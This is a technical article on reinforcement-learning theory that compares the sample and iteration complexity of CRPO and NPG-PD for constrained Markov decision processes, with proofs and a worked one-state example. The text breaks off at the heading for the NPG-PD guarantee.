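# Primal-only versus primal-dual sample complexity for constrained Markov decision processes

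## Constrained Markov decision processes and the two quantities the bounds control

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step an agent observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to find a good policy from experience, without knowing those probabilities. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep every expected cost under a given limit.

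*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) uses a cart-and-pole simulation as a test. The agent earns a point for every step before the pole falls. It incurs one cost for driving the cart into certain zones and another whenever the pole leans more than six degrees. In a CMDP, the designer sets a limit on each cost, and the optimisation determines the trade-off between reward and cost. The designer could instead subtract a weighted sum of the costs from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP, but would have to guess the weights.

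Two algorithms have become reference points for this problem. CRPO (Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization), by Xu and colleagues, updates only the policy, stepping toward more reward while the cost limits hold and toward less cost when one of them does not. NPG-PD (Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual) updates the policy together with a dual variable that weights the cost. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) gives the fullest analysis of NPG-PD. For both methods, the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost provably shrink like 1/√T after T policy updates, but the theorems differ in which policy they cover, what they assume and how many samples each update uses.

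### The constrained problem

A discounted CMDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward function c_0(s,a), cost functions c_1, …, c_m with limits d_1, …, d_m, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution ρ over starting states. A policy π gives, for each state s, a probability π(a|s) to each action a. A reward or cost that arrives t steps from the start counts with weight γ^t. The value functions are

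V_i^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_i(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s, π ],

with i = 0 for the reward and i ≥ 1 for the costs. The state-action value Q_i^π(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the agent follows π from then on. The advantage A_i^π(s,a) = Q_i^π(s,a) − V_i^π(s) measures how much more reward, or cost, action a brings than the policy's own average choice in that state. Averaging V_i^π over the starting distribution ρ gives a single number J_i(π), and the problem is

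maximise J_0(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m.

π* denotes a solution. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, every J_i lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The limits d_i apply to expected costs, so a policy may satisfy all of them and still produce individual runs whose cost is far above d_i.

Ding and colleagues instead require an expected utility V_g to be at least a threshold b. The two forms are equivalent, because setting the utility to one minus the cost turns J_1(π) ≤ d into V_g(π) ≥ b with b = 1/(1−γ) − d. Ding and colleagues present the single-constraint case and remark that their guarantees extend to several constraints.

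### Not convex in the parameters, linear in the visits

Gradient methods need numbers to adjust. In the tabular softmax parametrisation there is one number θ(s,a) for each state-action pair, and

π_θ(a|s) = exp(θ(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(θ(s,a')).

Any policy that gives every action positive probability has this form, and all other policies are limits of such policies. The drawback is that the problem may not be convex in θ. A maximisation problem is convex if its objective is concave and the straight line between any two feasible points stays feasible; a local optimum is then a global one. Ding and colleagues show with a small example (their Lemma 5) that both conditions can fail.

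In the example, with their utility turned into a cost, the agent chooses between "up" and "right" in a first state and, if it went right, chooses again in a second. Right then up earns reward 1. Right then right incurs cost 1. Take one policy that goes right with probability 3/4 in the first state and up with probability 3/4 in the second, and another that does each with probability 1/4. Their rewards are 9/16 and 1/16, which average to 5/16. The softmax parameters of the two policies are exact negatives of each other, so halfway between them lies the policy that tosses a fair coin in both states, and its reward is only 4/16. A concave function cannot dip below the average like this. Now replace 3/4 and 1/4 by 10/11 and 1/11. Each policy has an expected cost of 10/121, about 0.083, and satisfies a limit of 0.1. The halfway point is again the coin-tossing policy, whose cost is 0.25. (Ding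 and colleagues leave the discount factor out of these formulas; restoring it multiplies reward and cost by γ and, once the limit is scaled in the same way, changes nothing.)

The difficulty disappears in other coordinates. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

q_π(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π, s_0 ∼ ρ).

These frequencies sum to 1/(1−γ). Some papers multiply by 1−γ so that they sum to one, among them *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024). Either way the value of a policy is a weighted sum, J_i(π) = Σ_{s,a} q_π(s,a) c_i(s,a), and so is linear in q. The only other requirement on q, besides being nonnegative, is that visits balance: for every state s',

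Σ_a q(s',a) = ρ(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) q(s,a).

The left side counts visits to s', and the right side adds up starts in s' and discounted arrivals there. The objective, limits and balance equations are all linear in q, so the CMDP is a linear program. This equivalence is standard, and *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) takes it from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. A solution q gives the policy π(a|s) = q(s,a) / Σ_a' q(s,a'), and in a state with no visits the policy can choose any action. The admissible q also form a closed and bounded set, so a best policy exists whenever some policy meets the limits. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives this argument for problems with a fixed number of steps.

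We can average the occupancy measures of the two policies with cost 0.083, instead of their parameters, and recover a policy from the result. This policy goes right with probability 1/2 in the first state and up with probability 101/121, about 0.83, in the second. Its cost is again 10/121, and its reward is exactly the average of the two rewards. Averaging the occupancy measures of feasible policies always gives a feasible policy, while averaging their parameters may not. The convergence proofs rely on this hidden convexity, although the algorithms work with θ.

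Every linear program has a dual, and here the dual introduces the Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative weight λ_i on each cost. In the cost notation, the dual that *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out is

minimise Σ_s ρ(s) W(s) + Σ_i λ_i d_i over W and λ ≥ 0,

subject to W(s) ≥ c_0(s,a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) W(s') for all s and a.

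For fixed λ, the smallest such W is the optimal value function of an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original reward minus the costs weighted by λ. The dual problem is to find the optimal λ.

A linear-programming solver can solve a constrained Markov decision process when the transition probabilities are known and the number of states is modest. Ding and colleagues instead search over policies directly because they can monitor the quantities of interest during the search, use a neural network instead of a table when the state space is large, and estimate the gradients from simulated runs of the policy.

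### An example with one state

A very small CMDP illustrates most of what the bounds are about. It has one state, two actions and discount factor γ = 0.9. The action "fast" gives reward 1 and cost 1, while "slow" gives reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on the expected discounted cost is d = 4.

A policy is a single number p, the probability of playing fast. Each step contributes p on average and the discount weights sum to 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so J_0 = J_1 = 10p. The limit requires p ≤ 0.4 and reward increases with p, so the optimum is p = 0.4, with J_0(π*) = 4. The linear program gives the same answer. The visits to the two actions sum to 10 and the visits to fast may not exceed 4, so the solution is q = (4, 6), which corresponds to p = 0.4. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but here neither deterministic policy is optimal, because always playing slow earns no reward and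 always playing fast gives J_1 = 10, above the limit of 4.

For the multiplier, put the limit into the objective with weight λ. This gives the Lagrangian

J_0 − λ(J_1 − 4) = 10p(1 − λ) + 4λ.

The best reply is p = 1 when λ < 1, with value 10 − 6λ, and p = 0 when λ > 1, with value 4λ. The best value is smallest at λ* = 1, where it equals the constrained optimum of 4. The multiplier is also the rate at which the achievable reward rises with the limit d, so raising d from 4 to 4.1 raises the reward by 0.1. However, every p gives the same value of the Lagrangian at λ = 1, so knowing λ* is not enough to recover the optimal policy, which plays fast 40 per cent of the time.

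The always-slow policy has cost 0, which is 4 below the limit. No policy has a lower cost, so the Slater margin, the largest amount by which any policy's cost falls below the limit, is ξ = 4. The analysis of NPG-PD assumes that this margin is positive.

### Gap, violation and the two feasibility targets

The optimality gap of a policy π is J_0(π*) − J_0(π), where π* is the best policy that satisfies the constraints. Its violation of constraint i is [J_i(π) − d_i]_+, where [x]_+ = max(x, 0). A bound on only one of these quantities is of little use. For example, a policy that violates the constraints can have a higher J_0 than π*, which makes its optimality gap negative.

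An algorithm with target accuracy ε > 0 can aim for relaxed feasibility, where the gap and the violation are each at most ε, or strict feasibility, where the gap is at most ε and there is no violation. In the one-state example with ε = 0.5, every p from 0.35 to 0.45 meets the relaxed target, but only those from 0.35 to 0.40 meet the strict one.

| Probability of fast | J_0 and J_1 | Optimality gap | Constraint violation | Target met at ε = 0.5 |
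|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | neither |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | relaxed and strict |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | relaxed and strict |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | relaxed only |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 6 | neither |

For NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues bound the gap averaged over all T iterations and the positive part of the averaged excess cost, so slack in one iteration can offset excess in another. For CRPO, Xu and colleagues draw one policy at random from the iterations in which the estimated costs were acceptable, and bound its expected gap and expected violation. Neither theorem bounds the gap or violation of the final policy.

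### Iterations, samples and where the samples come from

Iteration complexity is the number of policy updates, or iterations, an algorithm needs to reach accuracy ε. Sample complexity is the amount of experience used in those updates. The two can differ greatly. For the tabular case, Ding and colleagues report O(1/ε²) iterations but O(1/ε⁴) sampled trajectories, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 multiplies the bound on updates by a hundred and the bound on trajectories by ten thousand.

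The number of samples an update needs depends on the access that the analysis assumes. With exact gradients, the algorithm receives the true values V and Q of its current policy at every iteration, so only the number of iterations T needs to be counted. The main tabular theorem for NPG-PD assumes exact gradients, so it covers the optimisation but not the amount of data needed.

With trajectory sampling, the agent has to estimate values by running its policy. Ding and colleagues stop each run after every step with probability 1−γ and add up the rewards or utilities without discounting. A run reaches step t with probability γ^t, which is the weight discounting would apply, so the undiscounted sum is correct on average. One round of their gradient estimator takes 2/(1−γ) transitions in expectation, or 20 at γ = 0.9. Xu and colleagues instead train a critic, which estimates state-action values,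 on single transitions under the current policy. They therefore count transitions, so comparing their result with that of Ding and colleagues, who count trajectories, requires a conversion.

A generative model is stronger than either form of sampling. It is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair it is queried on, including pairs the current policy would almost never reach. In *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, the algorithm for the discounted problem may query every pair once per time step, so a single step can use |S||A| samples. This access removes the exploration problem, so a sample bound proved with it may not hold for an agent that can only follow its own trajectories.

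### Two tools behind both proofs

The performance difference lemma, which Xu and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford's work of 2002, compares any two policies π and π':

J_i(π) − J_i(π') = (1/(1−γ)) E[ A_i^{π'}(s,a) ], with s ∼ ν_π and a ∼ π(·|s).

Here ν_π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_a q_π(s,a) is the share of discounted time that π spends in state s. The lemma follows from summing the terms γ^t [c_i(s_t,a_t) + γ V_i^{π'}(s_{t+1}) − V_i^{π'}(s_t)] along a run of π. The V terms cancel in pairs except for the first, which leaves J_i(π) − J_i(π') on average. Given s_t and a_t, each bracket has mean A_i^{π'}(s_t,a_t), and collecting the discount weights by state gives the lemma. In the one-state example, the lemma correctly gives the change in reward from p' to p as 10[p(1−p') − (1−p)p'] = 10(p−p').

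The lemma is useful because we can set π = π*. The gap in value between π* and the current policy then becomes an average of the current policy's advantages, which the algorithm can estimate, over the states that π* visits. The distribution of those states is unknown, but it stays fixed while the policy changes, so a proof can add up the errors from many iterations under the same weighting.

The other tool is the form that the natural policy gradient (NPG) takes for tabular softmax policies. An ordinary gradient step moves θ in the direction in which J_i rises fastest. NPG first multiplies the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, F(θ) = E[∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ], which measures how strongly a change in θ changes the action probabilities. In the tabular case the product simplifies to A_i^π(s,a)/(1−γ), up to a constant in each state that has no effect on the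 policy. A step of size α toward more reward is then

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( α A_0^{π_t}(s,a)/(1−γ) ) / Z_t(s),

where Z_t(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Each action's probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on its advantage, as in the multiplicative-weights method of online learning. How often the policy visits s no longer matters for the update there. Xu and colleagues print the rule with Q in place of A; since the two differ by V(s), which is the same for all actions, normalisation removes the difference. CRPO puts either the reward's advantage or minus one cost's advantage into the exponent, and NPG-PD puts in A_0 − Σ_i λ_i A_i.

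The two tools fit together. Taking logarithms in the update expresses the advantage through log(π_{t+1}/π_t), and inserting this into the lemma with π = π* gives, for an exact reward step,

J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t) = (1/α) E[ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) + log Z_t(s) ], with s ∼ ν_{π*}.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_a π*(a|s) log(π*(a|s)/π_t(a|s)), measures how far the current action probabilities are from the optimal ones. When the KL terms are summed over consecutive steps of this kind, all but the first and last cancel, and the first is at most log|A| if the starting policy is uniform. Xu and colleagues bound the remaining term, log Z_t, using how much a single step can improve the objective.

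## CRPO: switching between reward steps and cost steps

At each step, CRPO uses the natural policy gradient to increase the reward if the estimated costs are acceptable, and otherwise to reduce one of the costs that are too high. The starting policy does not have to satisfy the cost limits.

The switching rule comes from convex optimisation. *Algorithms for stochastic optimization with expectation constraints* (Lan and Zhou, 2016) introduced cooperative stochastic approximation, which follows a noisy gradient of the objective when the estimated constraint is within a tolerance and a gradient of the constraint otherwise. Xu and colleagues applied the rule to CMDPs, where the objective and constraints may be non-convex in the policy parameters, and extended it from one constraint to several.

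### One iteration, step by step

CRPO takes a starting policy π_0, a number of iterations T, a policy step size α and a tolerance η. It also keeps a set N_0, which starts empty. Iteration t runs as follows.

1. The critic estimates the state-action values of the current policy π_t, once for the reward and once for each cost. Call the estimates Q̄_i(s,a). In the tabular version the critic uses temporal-difference learning: after each observed transition it moves its estimate for the pair (s,a) a little toward the reward or cost just received plus γ times its estimate for the next pair.
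2. The algorithm turns these into cost estimates, J̄_i = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s) π_t(a|s) Q̄_i(s,a). This takes no further interaction with the environment, though it does take knowledge of the starting distribution ρ.
3. It compares every J̄_i with d_i + η.
4. If all of them pass, it adds π_t to N_0 and takes a reward step, the NPG update with α Q̄_0(s,a)/(1−γ) in the exponent.
5. If at least one fails, it picks any failing cost i and takes a cost step, the same update with −α Q̄_i(s,a)/(1−γ) in the exponent.

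After T iterations, CRPO returns a policy drawn uniformly at random from N_0.

N_0 contains the policies that passed the test, as they were before the reward step. A reward step may produce a policy whose cost exceeds the threshold, but that policy enters N_0 only if it also passes the test.

Lan and Zhou's method returns a weighted average of the points at which it took objective steps, and convexity guarantees that this average is no worse than the points are on average. Averaging softmax parameters has no such guarantee, as the two-state example of Ding and colleagues showed, so CRPO instead draws one policy at random and bounds its expected performance.

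CRPO is also designed to let a cost step reduce any failing cost. Its proof uses the same minimum progress for every cost step, whichever failing cost the step reduces. *A switching proximal gradient method for constrained difference-of-convex optimization problems* (2026), which covers functions that are differences of two convex functions, instead always steps on a most violated constraint.

Xu and colleagues argue that the immediate switch is an advantage over primal-dual methods. A multiplier that has grown during a violation takes time to shrink, and until it does, the policy keeps moving toward lower cost even though the limits already hold. CRPO instead switches back to reward steps at the next test. However, an estimation error near the threshold can turn a reward step into a cost step, or the reverse.

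### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues covers tabular softmax policies and any starting parameters. The policy step is

α = (1−γ)^1.5 / √(|S||A|T),

and the tolerance η is of order √(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T). Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the critic's randomness, the returned policy π_out satisfies

J_0(π*) − E[J_0(π_out)] ≤ Θ( √(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T) ),

E[J_i(π_out)] − d_i ≤ Θ( √(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T) ) for every cost i.

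Θ(·) means "of the order of", and the expectations are over the final draw from N_0 only. Both quantities therefore fall below ε after a number of updates T of order |S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²). The theorem also requires an accurate critic at every iteration, which makes the sample count much larger than the update count.

Since α and η both depend on T, the user has to fix the number of iterations in advance. The tolerance also depends on something the Θ hides. In the full statement its constant includes

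D_0 = E[ KL(π*‖π_0) ], with s ∼ ν_{π*},

the divergence of the starting policy from the optimal one, averaged over the states that π* visits. Nobody knows this number before solving the problem. With a uniform starting policy, the bound log|A| can stand in for it.

The starting policy therefore still matters, even though any starting parameters are allowed. In the one-state example, where π* plays fast with probability 0.4, D_0 is 0.02 if the starting policy uses equal probabilities and 2.1 if it plays fast once in a thousand steps. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that D_0 is infinite if the starting policy rules out an action that π* uses in a state it visits. Softmax policies avoid this because they give every action positive probability. When an agent faces a series of similar CMDPs, Khattar and colleagues'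 method uses the earlier ones to learn a starting policy that makes D_0 small for the next.

### Adding up reward steps and cost steps

The proof (Appendix B of Xu and colleagues, Lemmas 7 to 9) is easiest to follow with an exact critic. It starts from the reward-step identity derived earlier, in which the gap of π_t equals (D_t − D_{t+1} + E[log Z_t(s)])/α. Here D_t is the averaged divergence of π_t from π*, defined like D_0, and the expectation is over the states that π* visits.

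The term log Z_t is never negative, because the advantages in the exponent average to zero under π_t and the exponential is convex. Xu and colleagues bound it from above by showing that E[log Z_t]/α is at most 1/(1−γ) times the step's improvement in reward, when starting states are drawn from the distribution of states that π* visits.

With a fixed objective, these improvements would telescope too. Their sum could not exceed the largest possible reward, and the average gap would shrink like 1/T. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves convergence for a single fixed objective, at a rate that does not depend on the number of states or actions. Switching breaks the second telescope, since a cost step can undo the reward gained before it and the next reward step can gain it again. Xu and colleagues therefore bound each improvement separately by the length of the step, which gives

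E[log Z_t]/α ≤ αG, with G = 2 c_max² |S||A| / (1−γ)³,

where c_max is the largest reward or cost in one step. An error of αG at each of T steps is the reason why α has to shrink with T and why the rate is 1/√T.

The printed derivation of G drops a factor of 1/(1−γ) between two lines, but this matters little when the critic is exact. The exponent in Z_t has mean zero and, for rewards between 0 and c_max, a range of at most αc_max/(1−γ)². Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on such exponential averages, then gives E[log Z_t]/α ≤ αc_max²/(8(1−γ)⁴). This is below αG whenever 1/(1−γ) ≤ 16|S||A|, a condition that fails only when the effective horizon is very long relative to the size of the table.

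A cost step is a reward step on minus the cost, so the same argument gives, for a step on cost i,

J_i(π_t) − J_i(π*) ≤ (D_t − D_{t+1})/α + αG.

The divergence D_t here is the same one as in the bound for reward steps. It compares π_t with π*, under the visits of π*, and neither depends on the function that the step improves. The D terms therefore cancel across the whole run, however the two kinds of step interleave. With N_i for the set of steps on cost i, the sum over all T iterations is

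Σ_{t∈N_0} [J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)] + Σ_i Σ_{t∈N_i} [J_i(π_t) − J_i(π*)] ≤ D_0/α + αGT.

Lan and Zhou prove an inequality of the same form, with a general distance to the comparison point in place of D_t. They need convexity to relate a step along the gradient to a gap in function value. In the CMDP, the performance difference lemma gives this relation without convexity.

The limits come in at this point. CRPO takes a cost step on i only when J_i(π_t) > d_i + η, and J_i(π*) ≤ d_i because π* is feasible. Every bracket in the second sum is therefore larger than η, and

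Σ_{t∈N_0} [J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)] + η(T − |N_0|) ≤ B, where B = D_0/α + αGT.

Each cost step uses up at least η of the budget B. With α proportional to 1/√T, B grows like √T, so the budget per step, B/T, shrinks like 1/√T. A tolerance η of the same order is therefore enough to ensure that not every step is a cost step.

With an inexact critic, a cost step contributes at least η minus the critic's error, and B gains a term of order 1/(1−γ)² times the sum of the errors over the run. Xu and colleagues require an error of at most √((1−γ)|S||A|/T) at each iteration, measured as the Euclidean norm over all state-action pairs. At that accuracy, the extra term has the same order as the rest of B.

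### Two cases for the set N_0

The theorem sets η so that ηT ≥ 2B. (Xu and colleagues print an η with c_max² where this condition needs 2c_max², which affects only the constant.) N_0 cannot be empty, because otherwise every step would be a cost step and the inequality would give ηT ≤ B. The proof then bounds the average gap over N_0 by treating two cases, based on the sign of the sum of gaps.

If the sum is zero or negative, the policies in N_0 are on average at least as good as π*, and there is nothing more to prove. This can happen because these policies may exceed the limits by η and earn extra reward by doing so.

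If the sum is positive, dropping it from the inequality leaves η(T − |N_0|) ≤ B ≤ ηT/2, so |N_0| ≥ T/2, meaning at least half the steps were reward steps. Dropping the cost-step term instead shows that the sum of gaps is at most B, and dividing by |N_0| gives an average gap of at most 2B/T ≤ η.

Khattar and colleagues give a shorter argument for the exact critic. If the average gap over N_0 were larger than η, the left side of the inequality would exceed η|N_0| + η(T − |N_0|) = ηT, which is impossible once ηT ≥ B. The argument needs no case split and no lower bound on |N_0|, and it works with half the tolerance, although their lemma keeps the factor of two in its condition. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) uses a similar contradiction to show that, for convex functions, objective steps occur when several machines jointly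 train one model.

The violation bound requires no summing. Each policy in N_0 passed the test J̄_i ≤ d_i + η, so its true cost is at most d_i + η plus the critic's error. Xu and colleagues state this for the expected cost of the random draw, but it holds for every member of N_0. The gap bound holds only for the average over N_0, and individual members can have much larger gaps.

The expected violation is at most η + √((1−γ)|S||A|/T). To prove this, Xu and colleagues divide the critic's total error by T/2, which is valid only if N_0 contains at least half the iterations. If N_0 contains fewer, the bound still follows from the accuracy they already require of the critic at each iteration.

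### What the proof uses about π*

The proof uses the optimal policy π* only in the starting divergence D_0 and in the inequality J_i(π*) ≤ d_i. It doesn't use the fact that π* is optimal, so the same bound holds against any feasible policy, with that policy's divergence in place of D_0. The proof also doesn't use a multiplier, the dual problem, or a policy whose costs are strictly below their limits, so the Slater margin ξ does not appear in Theorem 1.

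For this reason, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted CRPO to robust CMDPs in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. In a robust CMDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and the reward and constraints are evaluated at their worst case over that set. Strong duality can fail in this setting, so the constrained optimum and the dual optimum may differ.

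The switching argument only partly carries over here, so avoiding duality is not enough by itself to extend the argument to a harder problem. The bound on the gap is of order 1/√T plus a constant proportional to the diameter of the set of possible transition probabilities, and more iterations do not remove the constant. The first version of the paper omitted the constant because one step of the proof mishandled negative advantages, a mistake that was found during public review.

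The proof requires a positive tolerance. With η = 0, the cost steps contribute nothing to the inequality, and N_0 may stay empty. If the limit in the one-state example were d = 0, only the always-slow policy would be feasible, and a softmax policy can approach it but never reach it. CRPO with η = 0 would then take cost steps forever and have no policy to return, whereas with η = 0.5 it would accept a policy as soon as the cost fell to 0.5.

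### The one-state example

Consider again the limit d = 4, where π* has reward and cost 4. If CRPO starts from equal probabilities and uses exact values with a tolerance of η = 0.5, it tests whether J_1 ≤ 4.5.

Choosing fast instead of slow for one step changes the reward and the cost by 1 each and affects nothing afterwards, so the two state-action values differ by 1. A reward step therefore raises the log-odds log(p/(1−p)) by α/(1−γ) = 10α, and a cost step lowers them by the same amount. The log-odds start at 0.

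With α = 0.05, each step changes the log-odds by 0.5. The starting cost of 5.0 fails the test, so CRPO takes a cost step, which lowers the log-odds to −0.5, where p = 0.378 and the cost is 3.78. This cost passes, so CRPO records the policy in N_0 and takes a reward step, which returns the cost to exactly 5.0. The run then alternates between these two policies, and N_0 contains only copies of the policy with cost 3.78.

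With α = 0.01, each step is 0.1. The first two cost steps lower the cost from 5.0 to 4.75 and then to 4.502, which still narrowly exceeds the threshold. A third lowers it to 4.26. The run then alternates between 4.50 and 4.26 and returns a policy with cost 4.26. With α = 0.001, the run takes 21 cost steps in a row and then alternates between 4.50 and 4.48.

| Policy step α | Costs it alternates between | Cost and reward of the returned policy | Optimality gap | Constraint violation |
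|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 and 3.78 | 3.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.50 and 4.26 | 4.26 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 4.50 and 4.48 | 4.48 | −0.48 | 0.48 |

Only the largest step size gives a feasible answer, and it does so by luck. A single step skips every policy with a cost between 3.78 and 5.0, including the optimal one, and lands within the cost limit. Running for longer would not help, because the iterates never leave the two policies at the ends of this range.

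With smaller steps, CRPO's iterates gather around a cost of 4.5 rather than 4, because it takes reward steps up to a cost of d + η. As α shrinks with η held fixed, the violation of the returned policy approaches η, so no one could prove a general violation bound smaller than η for this algorithm. All three returned policies meet the relaxed target for ε = 0.5. To drive the violation toward zero, the user must also reduce η, which is why Theorem 1 scales η with 1/√T.

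We can check the budget inequality against the run with α = 0.01. In the long run, half the steps are reward steps with a gap of −0.256, and half are cost steps at a policy whose cost is 0.502 above that of π*, so the average per step is 0.123. The advantages of the two actions differ by only 1 in this example, and Hoeffding's lemma gives an allowance of 12.5α = 0.125 per step, so the inequality is nearly tight. The guarantee applies to this run because 0.125 is well below η = 0.5 and the starting term D_0/α is only about 2 in total. For α = 0.05 the allowance is 0.625, which is above η, so the argument gives no guarantee even though the run ended well.

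The general constants are far more pessimistic. They allow for values that differ by up to 10 between actions and include the factor |S||A|. At α = 0.01, the condition of Khattar and colleagues requires a tolerance of at least 80, in a problem where no cost exceeds 10. Reducing the tolerance to 0.5 requires a step size of about 0.00003 and about 5,200 updates. The full statement by Xu and colleagues, which also accounts for critic error, requires around two million updates. The theorem is much more informative about how the errors scale with T than about how long to run CRPO on a given problem.

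The random draw can return a poor policy even when the average reward is within the tolerance. Suppose the run instead starts at p = 0.1, safely under the limit, with α = 0.01 and T = 100. CRPO takes 20 reward steps as p rises and then alternates between cost and reward steps, so N_0 ends with 60 policies. Their average reward is 3.64, a gap of 0.36, which is within the tolerance. But N_0 includes the starting policy, which has a reward of 1, and CRPO returns it with probability 1/60.

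Ma and colleagues make the related complaint that CRPO can oscillate near the limits and does not save the best acceptable policy it has found. Their algorithm saves that policy and returns it.

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) modifies CRPO by combining the reward and cost gradients instead of always choosing one. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) uses this method with two thresholds around the cost limit, partly to reduce oscillation. When the cost is above the upper threshold, the method uses only the cost gradient, and when it is below the lower threshold, only the reward gradient. Between the thresholds it uses both, and if they conflict, it projects each onto the plane perpendicular to the other. In the one-state example the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so both projections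 would be zero and the policy would stop changing once its cost was between the thresholds.

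## NPG-PD: a natural policy gradient with a learned Lagrange multiplier

In each iteration, CRPO updates the policy using either the reward or a cost, while NPG-PD uses both. NPG-PD subtracts the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier λ, from the reward and takes a natural policy gradient step on the difference. It also updates λ, raising it when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit.

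With one cost and limit d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_0(π) − λ(J_1(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy meets the limit, the minimum of L over λ is J_0(π), attained at λ = 0. If it exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. Maximising this minimum over π is therefore equivalent to solving the CMDP.

The dual problem reverses the order of the two operations. Maximising over policies first gives the dual function Φ(λ) = max_π L(π, λ), and the optimal multiplier λ* minimises Φ. Ding and colleagues point out that an algorithm working on Φ alone would have to solve a complete unconstrained reinforcement learning problem every time it evaluated Φ. NPG-PD avoids this by taking only one policy step for each multiplier step.

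### One iteration

Given the current policy π_t and multiplier λ_t, NPG-PD computes

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( α[A_0^{π_t}(s,a) − λ_t A_1^{π_t}(s,a)]/(1−γ) ) / Z_t(s),

λ_{t+1} = Proj[ λ_t + β(J_1(π_t) − d) ].

The policy update is the multiplicative rule from before, with the advantage of the combined reward c_0 − λ_t c_1 in the exponent. The multiplier update takes a gradient step to reduce L, whose derivative with respect to λ is −(J_1(π) − d). Proj moves its argument to the nearest point in the interval [0, 2/((1−γ)ξ)]. As long as λ stays inside this interval, it equals its starting value plus β times the total excess cost so far, counting slack as negative.

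Both updates use the same pair (π_t, λ_t), so the excess cost of π_t changes the multiplier one iteration before it affects the policy.

The upper end of the interval depends on the Slater margin ξ, so the user needs a positive lower bound on ξ. Ding and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because users often know a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint.

### What the Slater margin says about the multiplier

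Let π̄ be a policy with J_1(π̄) ≤ d − ξ. Lemma 3 of Ding and colleagues states that

J_0(π*) = Φ(λ*) and 0 ≤ λ* ≤ (J_0(π*) − J_0(π̄))/ξ.

The equality is strong duality. It is a standard result, which follows from the linear program in the occupancy measure. The bound on λ* takes one line. Since Φ(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least the value of the Lagrangian at π̄:

J_0(π*) = Φ(λ*) ≥ J_0(π̄) − λ*(J_1(π̄) − d) ≥ J_0(π̄) + λ*ξ.

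Rearranging gives the bound. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it implies λ* ≤ 1/((1−γ)ξ), and the algorithm's interval for λ extends to twice this value. In the one-state example, π̄ is the always-slow policy, with reward 0 and margin 4. The lemma gives λ* ≤ 4/4 = 1, which is exact. The cruder bound, 1/((1−γ)ξ), is 1/(0.1 · 4) = 2.5, so the algorithm keeps λ between 0 and 5.

The factor of two matters in Lemma 4, which extracts a bound on the violation from a bound on the gap and violation together. Suppose C ≥ 2λ* and a policy π satisfies

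J_0(π*) − J_0(π) + C[J_1(π) − d]_+ ≤ δ.

Then [J_1(π) − d]_+ ≤ 2δ/C.

The lemma is needed because a policy that violates the limit can have a negative gap, which might offset the violation in the sum. Strong duality bounds how negative the gap can be. No policy has L(π, λ*) above Φ(λ*) = J_0(π*), so J_0(π*) − J_0(π) ≥ −λ*[J_1(π) − d]_+. Substituting this into the assumption gives (C − λ*)[J_1(π) − d]_+ ≤ δ, and C − λ* is at least C/2.

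The always-fast policy in the example shows why C has to exceed λ* = 1. Its gap is −6 and its violation is 6, so with C = 1 the sum is zero even though the policy violates the constraint. With C = 2 the sum is 6, and the lemma gives a violation of at most 6, which is again the exact value.

Ding and colleagues prove Lemma 4 using the function that gives the best achievable reward for each limit. In one line of the printed proof, they claim that a policy that violates the limit earns no more than π*, but the always-fast policy is a counterexample. The proof does not need this claim, because it only requires that the policy earn no more than the best reward achievable when the limit is relaxed by the amount of the policy's violation.

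### The guarantee

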